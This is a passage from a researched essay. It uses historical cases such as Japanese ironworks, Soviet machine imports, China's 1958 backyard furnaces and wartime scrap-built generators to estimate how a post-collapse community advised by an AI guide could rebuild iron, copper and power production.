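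With that income, Tanaka could afford to revive the large furnaces. In 1893 he brought in Noro Kageyoshi, a professor who had studied in Tokyo, London and Freiberg, along with one of Noro's pupils. Noro reshaped the inside of the furnace, rebuilt the chimneys and added ovens to roast the ore. The furnace ran on charcoal from January 1894 and on coke made from Japanese coal from August 1895, nearly 15 years after the works opened.

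Even then, Japan made very little iron. Kamaishi produced 13,000 tons in 1894, 65% of the national total, so Japan made about 20,000 tons for some 41 million people. That is about half a kilogram per person, compared with the 10 kilograms in the first milestone.

### Yawata

The government made similar mistakes at Yawata, in the south-west. It wanted a works that would turn ore into finished steel on one site. It bought the design and equipment from Germany and hired about 20 foremen and three senior engineers from there. During construction it raised the planned output from 60,000 tons a year to 90,000 and replaced three planned 60-ton furnaces with two of 160 tons.

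The first furnace started in February 1901. It made about 80 tons a day, half what its designers had promised, and the iron was unsuitable for steel. Each ton of iron took 1.7 tons of coke, when about one ton was normal. The managers shut the furnace down in July 1902. A second attempt to start it also failed before Noro took charge (Highlighting Japan, 2018). He had opposed giving the design to foreigners and had left the project.

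Noro found that the nozzles that blew air into the furnace were too wide and stuck out too far, that the coke was weak, and that the mixture of ore and other materials was wrong. He blamed designers who had no experience of Japanese raw materials. The steel-making furnaces also had faults. Imaizumi Kaichiro, who ran that department, visited their German designer in 1903 and learned that nobody had built one to that design before. Noro and his pupil Hattori Susumu altered the blast furnace, improved the coke and got the plant running steadily in 1904, after all but one of the German staff had left.

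Yawata's success depended on foreign knowledge as well as local knowledge. Noro and his pupils applied European metallurgy, which Noro had learned partly in Europe. Yawata also began to use ore from China, and it made its first profit in 1910 with the help of a new type of coke oven, which was also imported. Hayashi and Iida both wrote for a United Nations University project on how Japan became technologically self-reliant, so their accounts may give local engineers too much credit. Even Hayashi concedes that these engineers learned to correct designs before they could produce their own.

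The visiting engineers knew how to make iron in general but had not tested the local coke and ore. An AI guide would start with the same handicap, but it could have people crush samples of coke, roast small batches of ore and run a small furnace for a season before they built a large one. Such tests look likely to have avoided much of the 15-year delay at Kamaishi. But officials turned down much the same advice from Oshima in 1874 because they trusted the foreign expert more. If people deferred to an AI guide as readily, nobody would stop them from following it when it was wrong about a local fact.

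### What the machines contributed

Japan could replace some imported machines with simpler local versions. In 1872 the government opened a silk-reeling mill at Tomioka with French equipment and French instructors. A village headman's 15-year-old daughter worked there for a little over a year and then became the technical leader of a new mill in her home town. Its builders used wood instead of the copper, iron and brass used at Tomioka, and wire instead of glass. The new mill's silk was good enough to sell to foreign buyers at a high price, and similar mills eventually drove Tomioka out of business.

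Cotton spinning was harder for Japan to establish than silk reeling. Reeling silk takes mostly skilled hands and hot water, so carpenters could copy the equipment, but they could not copy a spinning frame with thousands of accurate metal parts. The government imported ten sets of English spinning machinery and sold them to private owners on easy terms. Two-thirds of the mills were bankrupt within ten years. They were too small to make a profit and lacked skilled workers, and their water wheels ran short of water in summer and when farmers flooded the rice fields. Cotton spinning became profitable in Japan only when companies bought much larger plants from abroad.

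The Soviet Union imported machines on a far larger scale. Between 1928 and 1934, foreign engineers designed several hundred of its industrial projects, supervised their construction and equipped them with the latest machinery. Melnikova-Raich (2010), in *The Soviet Problem with Two “Unknowns”*, traces many of the American contracts to Saul Bron, who ran the Soviet trading company Amtorg from 1927 to 1930. One was with Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect of Ford's factories, whose firm designed the tractor plant at Stalingrad. Arthur McKee's Cleveland company drew up plans for the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Germans were just as important. According to Gateway to Russia's *What role did Germany play in industrializing the USSR in the 1930s?*, the historian Boris Shpotov counted 170 technical-assistance agreements between 1923 and 1933, 73 of them with German companies.

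Rozengol'ts (1934), a Soviet official, gives the most useful figures for the third milestone in *Russia's Economic Growth*. He wrote that the country imported 70,000 lathes during the first five-year plan, and that the home-made share of lathes rose from 22% before the First World War to 38% during the plan. He was advertising Soviet progress, so he had no reason to understate the home-made share. Even on his figures, most of the lathes were foreign five years into a campaign that put industrialisation above everything else.

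The Soviet Union had about 150 million people, so 70,000 lathes come to about 47 for every 100,000. A region with open ruins might salvage lathes at that rate, although they would need power and repairs. The Soviet experience suggests that such a stock can be enough to start from. Machinery imports fell steeply after 1931, but Soviet industry kept growing, partly because factories equipped with imported machine tools had begun to make machine tools.

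In *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development*, Sutton (1971) searched systematically for major Soviet technologies from 1930 to 1945 and found only two, a synthetic rubber and a type of boiler. Sutton took this as proof of dependence on the West. It is also encouraging for an AI rebuilding industry, because it means a country can industrialise while discovering almost nothing. But the finding can't show whether Soviet workers could have built the same plants from drawings alone, because they never had to try.

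The Soviet state paid for machinery partly by exporting grain taken from farms it had forced into collectives. It kept exporting grain during the famine of 1932–33, when several million people died. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that the country could have industrialised almost as fast without collectivising its farms. A similar policy would be more dangerous for survivors than it was for Soviet farmers, because a low-tech group has less surplus food to take.

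South Korea's first integrated steelworks, at Pohang, depended on foreign help for almost everything except labour. A group of Western companies had agreed to build it but could not raise the money. Japan then financed it with export credits and with funds it had promised in the 1965 treaty that settled claims from its colonial rule. Japanese steel companies, including the successor to Yawata, supplied the engineers and a standard design that had worked elsewhere. Many of the Korean staff trained in Japanese plants before Pohang opened in 1973. A guide could supply the design, but its pupils would have no working steelworks to train in unless some skilled workers and machinery had survived.

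In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China with about 150 large projects, including steelworks, power stations and machine-tool factories, and Soviet loans paid for part of the equipment. China's later growth, which the disastrous Great Leap Forward interrupted, depended increasingly on trade. After 1978 China imported foreign factories as well as machines and exported what they made.

### How much of the speed came from advice

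Juhász and colleagues make the strongest case that knowledge mattered. They tested whether Japan's growth was fastest in the industries that had most to learn from British inventions, by comparing the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared much more vocabulary with the patents than charcoal manuals did. Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries with one standard deviation more overlap increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster.

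The pattern appeared in Japan only from about 1890, after the translators had done most of their work. Juhász and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, and on average none in regions with few technical books in their own language. The timing of Japan's export growth also supports their argument. Manufactured goods made up between a fifth and a quarter of Japan's exports for 15 years after the Restoration, although the country was open to trade and the government had completed many of its reforms by 1875. This share then rose to about 60% between 1883 and 1896.

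They describe technical knowledge as perhaps necessary but not sufficient, and their evidence does not show what it could do alone. They measure success by exports, which assumes foreign customers. Readers of those translated books could also buy the machines described in them. Many textbooks for Japanese spinners were translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, an English maker of spinning machinery.

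Comparing Japan with China gives some idea of how much knowledge adds when people already have machines. Juhász and colleagues cite Gregory Clark's estimates of how much modern textile mills produced per unit of capital in 1910. In the two branches of the industry he studied, Japanese mills reached 96% and 98% of the British level, and Chinese mills reached 79% and 66%. If the whole gap between Japan and China were due to knowledge, it would have made the same machinery about 20% to 50% more productive. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the gain from replacing hand spinning with a mill.

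Other economic historians give knowledge a smaller role. Allen explains the slow spread of industry mainly by prices, since the same machines were profitable in high-wage Britain but not where labour was cheap. On this view, an Indian or Chinese merchant who fully understood the steam engine would still have been right not to buy one. Survivors could choose to build unprofitable machines anyway, if they had food to spare.

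Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* allows 500 years for the last stage. Much of that time presumably went into making discoveries, which a guide would shorten. But survivors would lack the imported machines and foreign customers that helped China move most of its workers out of farming in about 50 years.

Ironmaking gives a rough lower limit on how long rebuilding would take. Hayashi estimates that Japan took 40 years, from the 1850s to the 1890s, to catch up with a technology that had developed over 200 years, and that South Korea later did the same in 20. If a guide had prevented the 15-year delay at Kamaishi, Japan might have needed about 25. These times cover one industry in countries that could order a furnace, locomotive or lathe from abroad and have it within a year or two. People who had to make those things first would need longer.

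## Groups that had instructions or know-how but no imports

Few groups have tried to make industrial goods from instructions alone, because people who can buy a machine usually do. Most of the groups that tried were at war or feared that a war was coming.

### Iron cannon from a Dutch book

The Saga domain in south-western Japan shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki harbour. In 1850 its lord wanted more heavy guns than he could cast in bronze, so his engineers tried to cast them in iron. They worked from a book by Ulrich Huguenin, a Dutch general who ran the state gun foundry at Liège. It described a reverberatory furnace, in which flames from a separate fire pass over the metal and the roof reflects the heat down onto it. Such a furnace only melts already smelted iron, but few impurities get in because the fuel does not touch the metal.

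No foreign expert took part, but the domain had many skilled people. Iida describes a team of mathematicians, metal casters, swordsmiths and scholars who read Dutch. Their chief engineer, Sugitani Yosuke, had helped translate Huguenin's book. According to Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace*, the domain chose people for their skill, regardless of social rank. Takeo City's *Cannon Casting in Takeo* reports that a family in the domain was already running a cannon foundry by 1836. According to Hasegawa's study of how Japanese ironmaking changed, *江戸と明治の製鉄技術* (2008), the makers of Arita porcelain knew how to make bricks that could withstand the furnace's heat.

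Saga City Board of Education's *幕末佐賀藩の鋳鉄関連施設* (2010) summarises the account of the work that Sugitani wrote in 1852. The clay came from nearby hills where potters dug theirs. The Saga domain did without imports from abroad, but it bought its iron and charcoal from other parts of western Japan.

The first furnace took four months to build. In the first melt, the workers loaded 900 kilograms of iron. About half of it melted, and only 30 kilograms ran out. Huguenin had warned that iron turns thick, like syrup, if the furnace is not hot enough. Sugitani recognised the problem after the second melt, but the third and fourth failed too. The fifth, about nine months after building began, produced the first gun.

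It took another year to make a good gun. The engineers tested guns by increasing the powder until the barrel burst, then examined the broken metal. For the eighth casting they made a solid barrel and bored it by hand, because the water wheel for the boring machine was not ready. The hole was off-centre, and the gun burst with only a small charge. Once the wheel was working, the machine bored about 30 centimetres in 24 hours, but it often broke down, and later the water fell too low to turn the wheel.

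Sugitani was first satisfied with how the iron flowed at the fourteenth melt, in the summer of 1852. He judged the gun cast from it slightly worse than a Western one. For the fifteenth melt, the workers ran four furnaces at once and melted 7.2 tonnes of iron to cast a gun that fired a 36-pound ball. The domain had four guns of this size by the autumn, a little over two years after it started building.

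Even these guns were not fully reliable. Two of the 36-pounders burst in 1857 at a battery defending Edo, now Tokyo, and the domain blamed the composition of the iron. In 1854 Sugitani and a colleague had got permission to enter the Dutch trading post at Nagasaki, where they showed samples of their iron and asked whether it was suitable. Oshima Takato, who built the first furnace at Kamaishi, had argued that iron smelted from sand, as most Japanese iron was, would never make good cannon. When Dutch visitors asked in 1858 why the barrels were so thick, they were told that the casting method was still imperfect and the extra metal was a precaution.

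A guide could have prevented many of the failed melts. It could also have had workers build all four furnaces at once, whereas Saga began the second only after the first had produced a gun. But the first boring machine took 11 months to make, and boring a gun took more than a month. Unless extra carpenters and smiths could have finished the machine sooner, Saga would still have needed about a year.

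Other domains used the same book with mixed results, which gives some idea of how much the book contributed. Satsuma and Tottori succeeded. At Nirayama, near Edo, the shogun's officials had translators and bricks that could withstand 1,700°C, but their furnace worked badly when they first lit it in 1855. Hasegawa reports that it stood idle for two years, until Sugitani and a team of Saga craftsmen rebuilt it.

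The Chōshū domain did worse. It sent four men to Saga in 1855 to learn the method, but Saga refused to share it, according to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. One of the men brought back rough sketches, and the furnace that Chōshū built from them failed. Hasegawa also blames a shortage of money and the arrival of imported guns, which ended the experiments early. An AI that had already helped one group through its failures could pass on what it learned to every other group, unless the first group tried to keep the method secret.

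All this produced little iron. Hasegawa estimates that Saga made 125 guns between 1852 and 1865. If each had needed 7.2 tonnes of iron, the furnaces would have melted 900 tonnes in 14 years. The first milestone requires smelting 1,000 tonnes from ore in a single year.

### China's furnaces of 1958

A century later, the Chinese government tried to make iron from local materials on a far larger scale. China had modern steelworks by then, but too few railways to supply them and too little steel to build more. Small furnaces could reduce the need for railways because they could use nearby ore and fuel. In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, the historian of technology Donald Wagner (2011) considers the plan sensible but thinks the government expanded it far too quickly.

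China's steel quota for 1958 was 10.7 million tons, twice the previous year's output, according to MoMA's *The Great Leap Forward, China, 1958*. In April the government announced 13,000 small steelworks, and by mid-September officials claimed to have 350,000. That month Mao Zedong visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province and was so impressed that he called on everyone in the country to make iron and steel. Tens of millions of people, most of them farmers, built small furnaces, which became known as backyard furnaces.

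In August 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai reported that China had made 13.69 million tons of pig iron in 1958, 9.5 million in modern plants and about 4 million in small furnaces. His total excluded another 4 to 5 million tons that was unfit for steel and good only for simple farm tools. If all of the excluded iron came from small furnaces, about half of what they made was unfit for steel.

People made some of the iron by melting down useful tools and cutlery, and the resulting metal was usually worthless, according to the catalogue entry for a campaign poster, *Blast furnaces rise in level ground releasing red rays everywhere*. MacroPolo's *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (2018) describes the backyard iron as too brittle for industry. Wagner is less dismissive of the iron from small traditional furnaces in remote areas. He thinks much of it lay rusting for years mainly because nobody could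 transport it.

Iron good enough for a hoe is valuable to survivors even if no steelworks would accept it. The 4 million tons that Zhou did count came to about 6 kilograms per person for China's roughly 650 million people, more than half the rate that the first milestone requires. People who already knew how to make iron probably produced most of it. At Fenghuangwo, in a mountainous area where villagers had never stopped making iron, farmers built several hundred furnaces of a local type and produced 700 tons of pig iron and 100 tons of wrought iron. These figures come from a propaganda magazine, but Wagner finds them believable. They imply that each furnace made a few tons at most, so a region would need several hundred furnaces to reach 1,000 tonnes a year.

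The rest of the campaign failed for several reasons, and a guide would help with only some of them.

The most obvious problem was bad advice. Mao saw a furnace that looked simple and concluded that anyone could run one. Engineers and economists might have corrected him, but in 1957 the Communist Party had demoted or dismissed many of those who warned against its plans. A competent guide would have told villages without ore or fuel not to build furnaces, and would not have sent people to work at the furnaces during the harvest.

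Many villages would have failed even with good advice because they lacked suitable fuel and skilled operators. The smallest furnaces mostly burned charcoal, so making more iron meant cutting down forests. Those that burned coal usually produced iron with too much sulphur to turn into steel. Provincial governments printed handbooks on building and running small furnaces, but Wagner explains that a good operator judged the fire by its sounds, smells and colours, which took a long apprenticeship to learn. Most people who had served one lived in the poorest and most isolated districts. An AI guide with cameras and microphones could help a beginner judge colour and sound, but not smell.

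Costs varied just as widely. A survey of 104 small ironworks that used traditional methods found that a ton of pig iron cost 250 yuan on average, about five months' pay for an industrial worker. The cheapest works made it for 108 yuan and the most expensive for 852. The survey did not include the backyard furnaces.

**False reporting** hid these failures from the people in charge. Officials announced how many furnaces they had built, but Wagner says it is unclear how many made anything significant. He photographed the inside of one in Sichuan province and concluded from its condition that probably nobody had ever used it. Officials also exaggerated the 1958 grain harvest, claiming 375 million tons, whereas later official figures put it at about 200 million. The state then took grain from villages as if the surplus were real.

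A guide could check some of these claims by having people weigh iron in front of a camera. But it would see only what they showed it, and a village head who feared punishment for missing a target would have reason to show it only the one furnace that worked. The guide could create the same incentive to lie by setting targets that leaders enforced. The more readily people obeyed, the further a mistake would spread before anyone reported it. Starting with a few villages and rewarding them for reporting failures would be slower but safer.

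Scholars dispute how much the furnaces contributed to the famine of 1959–61, which killed millions of people, probably tens of millions. Wagner blames failed harvests and inept or corrupt leaders of the new communes, and thinks the backyard campaign was too short to have had major consequences. But the few months it lasted included the autumn harvest, and crops rotted in the fields because the people who should have gathered them were making iron. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attribute about a third of the later fall in grain output to moving labour and other resources from farming to industry. Their estimate covers all industry, including construction and city factories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the furnaces.

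A guide would have to either fit ironmaking around the farming year, leaving furnaces idle for months, or wait until farms produced enough surplus to support full-time smelters.

### Power and radios from scrap

People cut off from supplies have restored electricity and communication much faster than anyone has rebuilt heavy industry. Most information about the three cases below comes from journalists, film-makers and participants, who seldom recorded how long each device took to build, so the last column gives only an upper limit.

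| Group | What they salvaged | What they made | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders on Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, under blockade in the 1990s | Pipes, motors and vehicle parts, many from an abandoned copper mine | Water channels and wheels for dozens of small hydroelectric plants, and coconut oil to replace diesel | Several years for all the plants |
| Residents of Goražde, Bosnia, under siege from 1992 to 1995 | Car alternators, wire and scrap metal | Paddle wheels and floating platforms, which they moored in the river Drina | Within the three and a half years of the siege |
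| Allied prisoners at Sandakan, Borneo, in 1942 | A radio valve, an earpiece, wire and metal foil | Most of the smaller parts of a receiver, from materials such as foil, paper and string | A few months |

The islanders and the Bosnians made the large, crude parts themselves, such as wheels, floats and channels, and salvaged the parts that need precision or special materials. In a car's alternator, or generator, those parts are the windings, the bearings and the electronics that convert its output to direct current. A person with hand tools, timber and nails can build a paddle wheel in days but could not make these parts.

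The prisoners also made small electrical parts. They could make a capacitor, which stores electric charge, from scraps because it is just two sheets of foil with an insulator between them. They could not make the valve, the glass tube that amplifies the signal, because it needs a near-perfect vacuum and fine wires sealed through the glass. Soldiers elsewhere avoided the valve by building sets that detected the signal with a razor blade and a pencil lead and needed no power supply. These sets picked up only strong stations and still needed a factory-made earpiece, and like the prisoners' sets, they depended on somebody else's transmitter.

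A little power is very useful to people who have none, since it could light a clinic, charge a radio or help keep a guide running. But these generators were far too small to reach the second milestone. A car alternator delivers at most a kilowatt or so. Running day and night at half a kilowatt, one would produce about 4,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so a region of 100,000 people would need roughly 23,000 of them to reach the milestone. A rich region might have that many cars in its ruins, but it probably wouldn't have enough fast rivers to turn that many wheels.

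The alternators would not last long either. Manufacturers design them for several thousand hours of driving, and a year of continuous use is 8,760 hours, so the users would soon have to replace worn brushes and bearings. They could take these from other cars for a while, but eventually someone would have to make new bearings.

None of the three groups got that far. Bougainville had one of the largest copper mines in the world, but the mining company had shipped the ore abroad for smelting. The islanders took their wire from the wreckage and did not restart the mine or its power station. They were also fighting a war, and the blockade kept out medicines, so what they managed under such severe hardship doesn't show the most they could have done. A guide might have helped them smelt some copper, but they would still have needed people to dig, haul and make charcoal when many were struggling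 to feed themselves.

Coconut oil shows how much such solutions depend on the place. Many diesel engines will run on it, and on a tropical island coconuts grow nearby and the oil is usually liquid. The oil sets solid below about 25°C, so survivors in a cooler climate would have to press oil from another crop, on land that could have grown food, and they would still need the engine.

All of these people had grown up with industrial goods. Some of the islanders had worked at the mine, the residents of Goražde had owned cars, and the prisoners included trained signals officers. They knew what an alternator or a valve did and where to look for one. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died. A guide could tell their grandchildren what to look for in the ruins and how to connect it, but many of the bearings would have rusted by then.

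## The steps and quantities needed for metals and energy

Once salvaged parts run out, people have to make their own metal and power. Most steps use something an earlier step produces, so people can't choose the order freely. The table lists the steps for a group that has a guide, hand tools, ore and a stream but no salvage. The times are rough estimates, based partly on the cases in this section and the two before it. They cover building the equipment and practising until one small example works, which is far short of the milestones.

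| Step | Main inputs | What people need first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractory brick | Clay, sand, wood | Hand tools | 1 to 3 seasons |
| Charcoal | Wood, earth, leaves | Axes | 1 to 3 months |
| Bloomery iron | Ore, charcoal, clay | Charcoal, hand bellows | 6 months to 2 years |
| Water-powered bellows | Timber, leather, iron fittings | Bloomery iron | 6 to 12 months |
| Blast furnace | Ore, charcoal, limestone, stone | Refractory brick, water-powered bellows | 1 to 3 years |
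| Wrought iron and steel in bulk | Pig iron, fuel | Blast furnace | 1 to 3 years |
| Copper wire | Copper ore, charcoal, cloth | Bloomery iron, a little steel | 1 to 2 years |
| Generator | Copper wire, soft iron, bearings | Copper wire, a water wheel | 1 to 2 years |
| Steam engine | Cast iron, iron plate, fuel | Bulk iron, accurate boring | 3 to 10 years |

The critical path to a steam engine takes between 6 and 19 years and consists of charcoal, bloomery iron, water-powered bellows, the blast furnace and bulk wrought iron. Other people can make brick and copper wire at the same time, so these don't lengthen the path. A first generator could be ready after about 3 to 6 years, because a small one needs no blast furnace.

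### From clay and wood to steel

Ordinary brick softens in the heat of an iron furnace. Refractory brick withstands it because its clay contains plenty of alumina or silica and few impurities that melt easily. A guide could not reliably identify such clay by sight, so people would have to test-fire samples from several pits.

People make charcoal by heating wood with too little air for it to burn away. *Hopewell Furnace National Historic Site* (Straka and Ramer, 2010) describes how workers did this at a Pennsylvania ironworks that ran from 1771 to 1883. They stacked the wood around a central chimney, covered it with leaves and earth, and lit it from the top. According to the US National Park Service, a typical stack held 30 cords of wood (a cord is 3.6 cubic metres) and took 10 days to 2 weeks to char. Someone had to watch the stack day and night and plug any holes, or the wood would burn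 to ash.

With charcoal, a group can smelt iron in a bloomery, a clay shaft about waist high. The burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore. The iron never gets hot enough to melt, so it collects as a spongy lump called a bloom. A smith hammers the bloom while it is hot to squeeze out the waste.

Modern enthusiasts had to rediscover how to smelt iron well. Markewitz (2026) writes in *Standardized Reporting of Experimental Iron Smelting* that most early experimenters made little usable iron, many tried only once or twice, and few went on to turn a bloom into a working bar. His own workshop, Wareham Forge, had similar trouble at first. Its *IRON SMELT Experiment Overview* records a smelt from around 2004 in which the air pipe was at the wrong angle and the fire burned through the furnace, ending the run. Wareham Forge reports that a smelt there in 2012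 used 31.8 kilograms of ore and 49 kilograms of charcoal to make an 11.1-kilogram bloom in about five and a half hours.

The workshop took 20 years to complete 100 smelts, according to Wareham Forge's *Experimental Bloomery Iron Smelting DATA*, but it smelted only occasionally. A crew that smelted every third day would finish 100 in ten months. The guide could also start from what these smelters learned, since *100 Bloomery Iron Smelts* (2026) gives up to 55 measurements for each attempt. But the crew would have to pump its own air. The 2012 smelt used an electric blower that delivered 800 litres a minute, while the workshop's most dependable hand bellows deliver 500 to 550. Wareham Forge's *How Dense Are You?* explains that the workshop seldom uses these bellows because it is hard to gather enough people to work them.

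A blast furnace is taller than a bloomery and needs a stronger, steadier airflow, so it usually depends on a water wheel. In the hotter fire, the iron absorbs about 4% carbon, which lowers its melting point from around 1,540°C to 1,150°C. Liquid pig iron runs out at the bottom while workers keep loading ore at the top, so the furnace can run for months. The Saga domain's water-powered boring machine took 11 months to make, and water-powered bellows would probably take no longer.

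Pig iron is good for pots, stoves and machine frames but too brittle to forge. To make wrought iron, workers burn the carbon out. Many British forges needed charcoal for this until the end of the eighteenth century, according to the Historical Metallurgy Society's *The supply of fuel for post-medieval metal industries*. A guide could skip the charcoal method and teach puddling, which replaced it. Workers stir molten pig iron in a reverberatory furnace like Saga's, which can burn coal without adding much sulphur to the metal. To make steel, workers can pack wrought-iron bars in charcoal and heat them for a week or more, so some carbon soaks back in.

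### Copper, generators and acid

Copper melts at 1,085°C, which a good charcoal fire can reach. People make wire by pulling a copper rod through smaller and smaller holes in a steel plate, reheating it now and then to keep it soft. They then wrap the wire in cotton or silk and varnish it to insulate it. The work is slow, but medieval craftsmen did most of it.

Making copper pure enough for good wire is harder. A tenth of a per cent of phosphorus can roughly halve copper's electrical conductivity. Industry purifies copper by passing a current through a bath of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid, and supplying that current takes a generator. People would therefore build the first generators with impure or salvaged wire, and could then use the electricity to refine copper for better generators.

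Sulphuric acid is also used to make fertilisers, batteries, explosives and many other chemicals. Rodriguez describes a method, taken from Dartnell, in which survivors roast pyrite and react the gas with chlorine over charcoal. They could also use the older lead-chamber process, in which sulphur dioxide, steam and fumes from saltpetre react inside large lead-lined boxes. In theory, a tonne of pure pyrite yields about 1.6 tonnes of acid. The gases are poisonous, and it would be difficult to get enough lead. Each chamber needs many square metres of it, and the easiest sources would be old roofs and car batteries.

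Other basic chemicals are easier to make. Heating limestone or seashells to about 900°C makes quicklime for mortar and for treating sewage. Wood ash supplies an alkali for soap and glass. Baking wood in a closed vessel makes charcoal, and cooling the fumes gives acetic acid, methanol and tar.

Steam engines come last because their cylinders must be bored accurately enough to hold pressure. The early Newcomen engine tolerated a rough cylinder but turned only about 1% of its fuel's energy into work. It remained the standard engine in Britain until the last quarter of the eighteenth century, according to the Historical Metallurgy Society. Many pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost little. A village that had to cut wood to fuel one would do better to build another water wheel.

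### Iron for a town of 10,000

Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants 100 tonnes of iron a year. That is 10 kilograms per person, the same rate as in the first milestone.

The amount of charcoal needed depends on the furnace's efficiency. Straka and Ramer report that 50 American furnaces surveyed in 1878 used charcoal from an average of four cords of wood per ton of pig iron. In 1783, Oley Furnace in Pennsylvania needed about ten cords. The woodland around such furnaces grew about one cord per acre per year. The table applies these figures to the town, treating tons as tonnes and a bushel of charcoal as 9 kilograms. The last column assumes that a small foundry uses 300 to 500 kilograms of charcoal to melt a tonne of scrap.

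| For 100 tonnes a year | Ore, 1878 furnace | Ore, 1783 furnace | Melted scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 400 cords | 1,000 cords | 90 to 150 cords |
| Charcoal | 130 tonnes | 330 tonnes | 30 to 50 tonnes |
| Woodland in rotation | 160 hectares | 400 hectares | 35 to 60 hectares |
| Days of woodcutting | 200 | 500 | 45 to 75 |
| Ore or scrap | About 200 tonnes | About 200 tonnes | About 105 tonnes |

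"Woodland in rotation" is the total area the town must set aside so that it can cut one part each year and let the rest grow. With a 30-year rotation, the town in the second column would cut about 13 hectares a year.

On poorer soil, the town would need more woodland. Hardy and Dufey (2012), who studied ironmaking in what is now southern Belgium, estimate that 20-year-old woodland there yielded 80 to 100 cubic metres of stacked wood per hectare. That works out to about half of Hopewell's annual growth, so the town would need 320 to 800 hectares. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* reports the historian E. A. Wrigley's calculation that Britain could have produced at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year if half its land had been woodland for ironmaking. This implies about 9 hectares per tonne, or 900 for the town, which is close to the upper end of that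 range. Wrigley's figure may be higher because it allows for the fuel used to refine the iron.

Even 900 hectares would fit in a circle with a radius of 1.7 kilometres. People who cook and heat with wood often burn a tonne or more each per year, so the town's households would use several times as much wood as its furnace.

The labour is manageable too. Woodcutters at Hopewell averaged two cords a day with axes, according to the National Park Service, and a charcoal burner with one or two helpers could look after eight or nine stacks at once. On the 1783 figures, the town's work might break down as follows:

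- 500 days of cutting wood
- 450 days of making charcoal, for a crew of three working five months
- 400 days of digging ore, at half a tonne a day
- 1,250 days of carting charcoal, ore and iron, at half a tonne a day
- 1,200 days at the furnace, for a crew of 12 making a tonne a day

The total is 3,800 days of work, or about 15 people working 250 days a year. The rates for digging, carting and running the furnace are assumptions, but historical figures give a similar result. Hopewell had nearly 250 people on its payroll in the mid-1830s, and Iron Allentown's *Harvesting Wood* says the average charcoal furnace produced 1,000 tons a year. If Hopewell was average, it employed 25 people per 100 tons. More than 100 of them were woodcutters, but at two cords a day each, they could together have cut the year's supply in less than a month.

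The town could not sensibly get its 100 tonnes from bloomeries. If each smelt made an 11-kilogram bloom, it would need about 9,000 smelts a year, or 25 every day, plus more to make up for the iron that smiths lose in hammering. Wareham Forge used a team of six for a smelt with hand bellows in 2009. With teams of that size, 150 people would be smelting every day of the year, and cutting wood and digging ore would take more labour.

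A town with ore, woods and a stream could therefore meet the first milestone's rate with well under 1% of its people, once they knew how. Kamaishi's small furnaces averaged about 300 tons a year each, so the town would need one furnace running for about four months. Refining the iron might double the fuel and labour needed, but that would still be a small share of what the town has. Lack of skill, the need for local testing and possibly a lack of usable ore nearby would hold the town back in the early years.

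### What the ruins hold

Researchers usually estimate that rich countries have about 10 tonnes of steel and 150 to 250 kilograms of copper in use per person. A ruined town that once housed 10,000 people would contain around 100,000 tonnes of steel, enough to supply 100 tonnes a year for 1,000 years. If one person in ten survived, there would be ten times as much steel per person.

Much of this steel is inside concrete or in beams that people could hardly cut with hand tools. Cars are easier to take apart. If the ruins had one car for every two former residents, and each car contained 900 kilograms of iron and steel, the cars alone would hold 4,500 tonnes, a 45-year supply. The town would have to dismantle about two cars a week.

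The cars' body panels might not last 45 years, though. In a temperate climate, bare steel loses very roughly 10 to 50 micrometres a year from each exposed face, and more near the sea. A body panel is about 0.8 millimetres thick and rusts from both sides, so it would rust away 8 to 40 years after its paint failed. Engine blocks and axles would last much longer. A beam 10 millimetres thick would take 100 to 500 years to rust away. Rodriguez's estimate that some steel objects could last for thousands of years is therefore plausible only for thick pieces or ones in dry places. Copper corrodes at around a micrometre a year, so most of it would still be usable after centuries.

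In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, Dartnell pointed out that badly corroded metal is in effect a very rich ore. Pure iron oxide is 70% iron, compared with 48% in the ore from the 2012 smelt. But smelting rust takes several times as much fuel as melting scrap. A group that leaves thin steel outdoors for a generation loses most of scrap's advantage, so a guide should have people move the best pieces under cover early.

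Sorting scrap metal matters as much as storing it. Drills and cutting tools often contain tungsten, molybdenum, vanadium or cobalt, which keep them hard when hot. A low-tech group could not easily find or smelt these metals, and melting a drill with ordinary scrap would dilute them beyond recovery, but a smith can reshape or regrind the tool. Copper wiring should be kept out of melted car scrap because a small amount of copper makes steel crack during forging. The guide could teach people to tell steels apart by the sparks they throw from a grindstone.

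The strong magnets in modern motors and wind turbines would be among the hardest things to replace. Making them requires separating neodymium from very similar elements, then pressing and baking the powdered alloy without exposing it to air. Generators can instead use electromagnets, as they did in the nineteenth century. These are coils of wire around soft iron, powered by the generator's own current. Such generators are heavier and use more copper, but the ruins would hold plenty. Enough generators to meet the second milestone for 100,000 people might contain 50 tonnes of copper, and the region's former inhabitants would have left around 20,000 tonnes.

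### Whether enough fuel and ore remain

Some people worried about depletion argue that earlier generations took the richest and shallowest deposits, so a second industrial revolution would have to start with harder ones. The argument is most convincing for oil. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to get much of it. The argument also applies to copper, because many nineteenth-century miners worked ore containing several per cent of the metal, while today's mines often work ore with less than 1%. Copper salvaged from the ruins makes up for this while it lasts. Iron is less of a concern because modern companies ignore many deposits that are too small for them but could supply a town for centuries.

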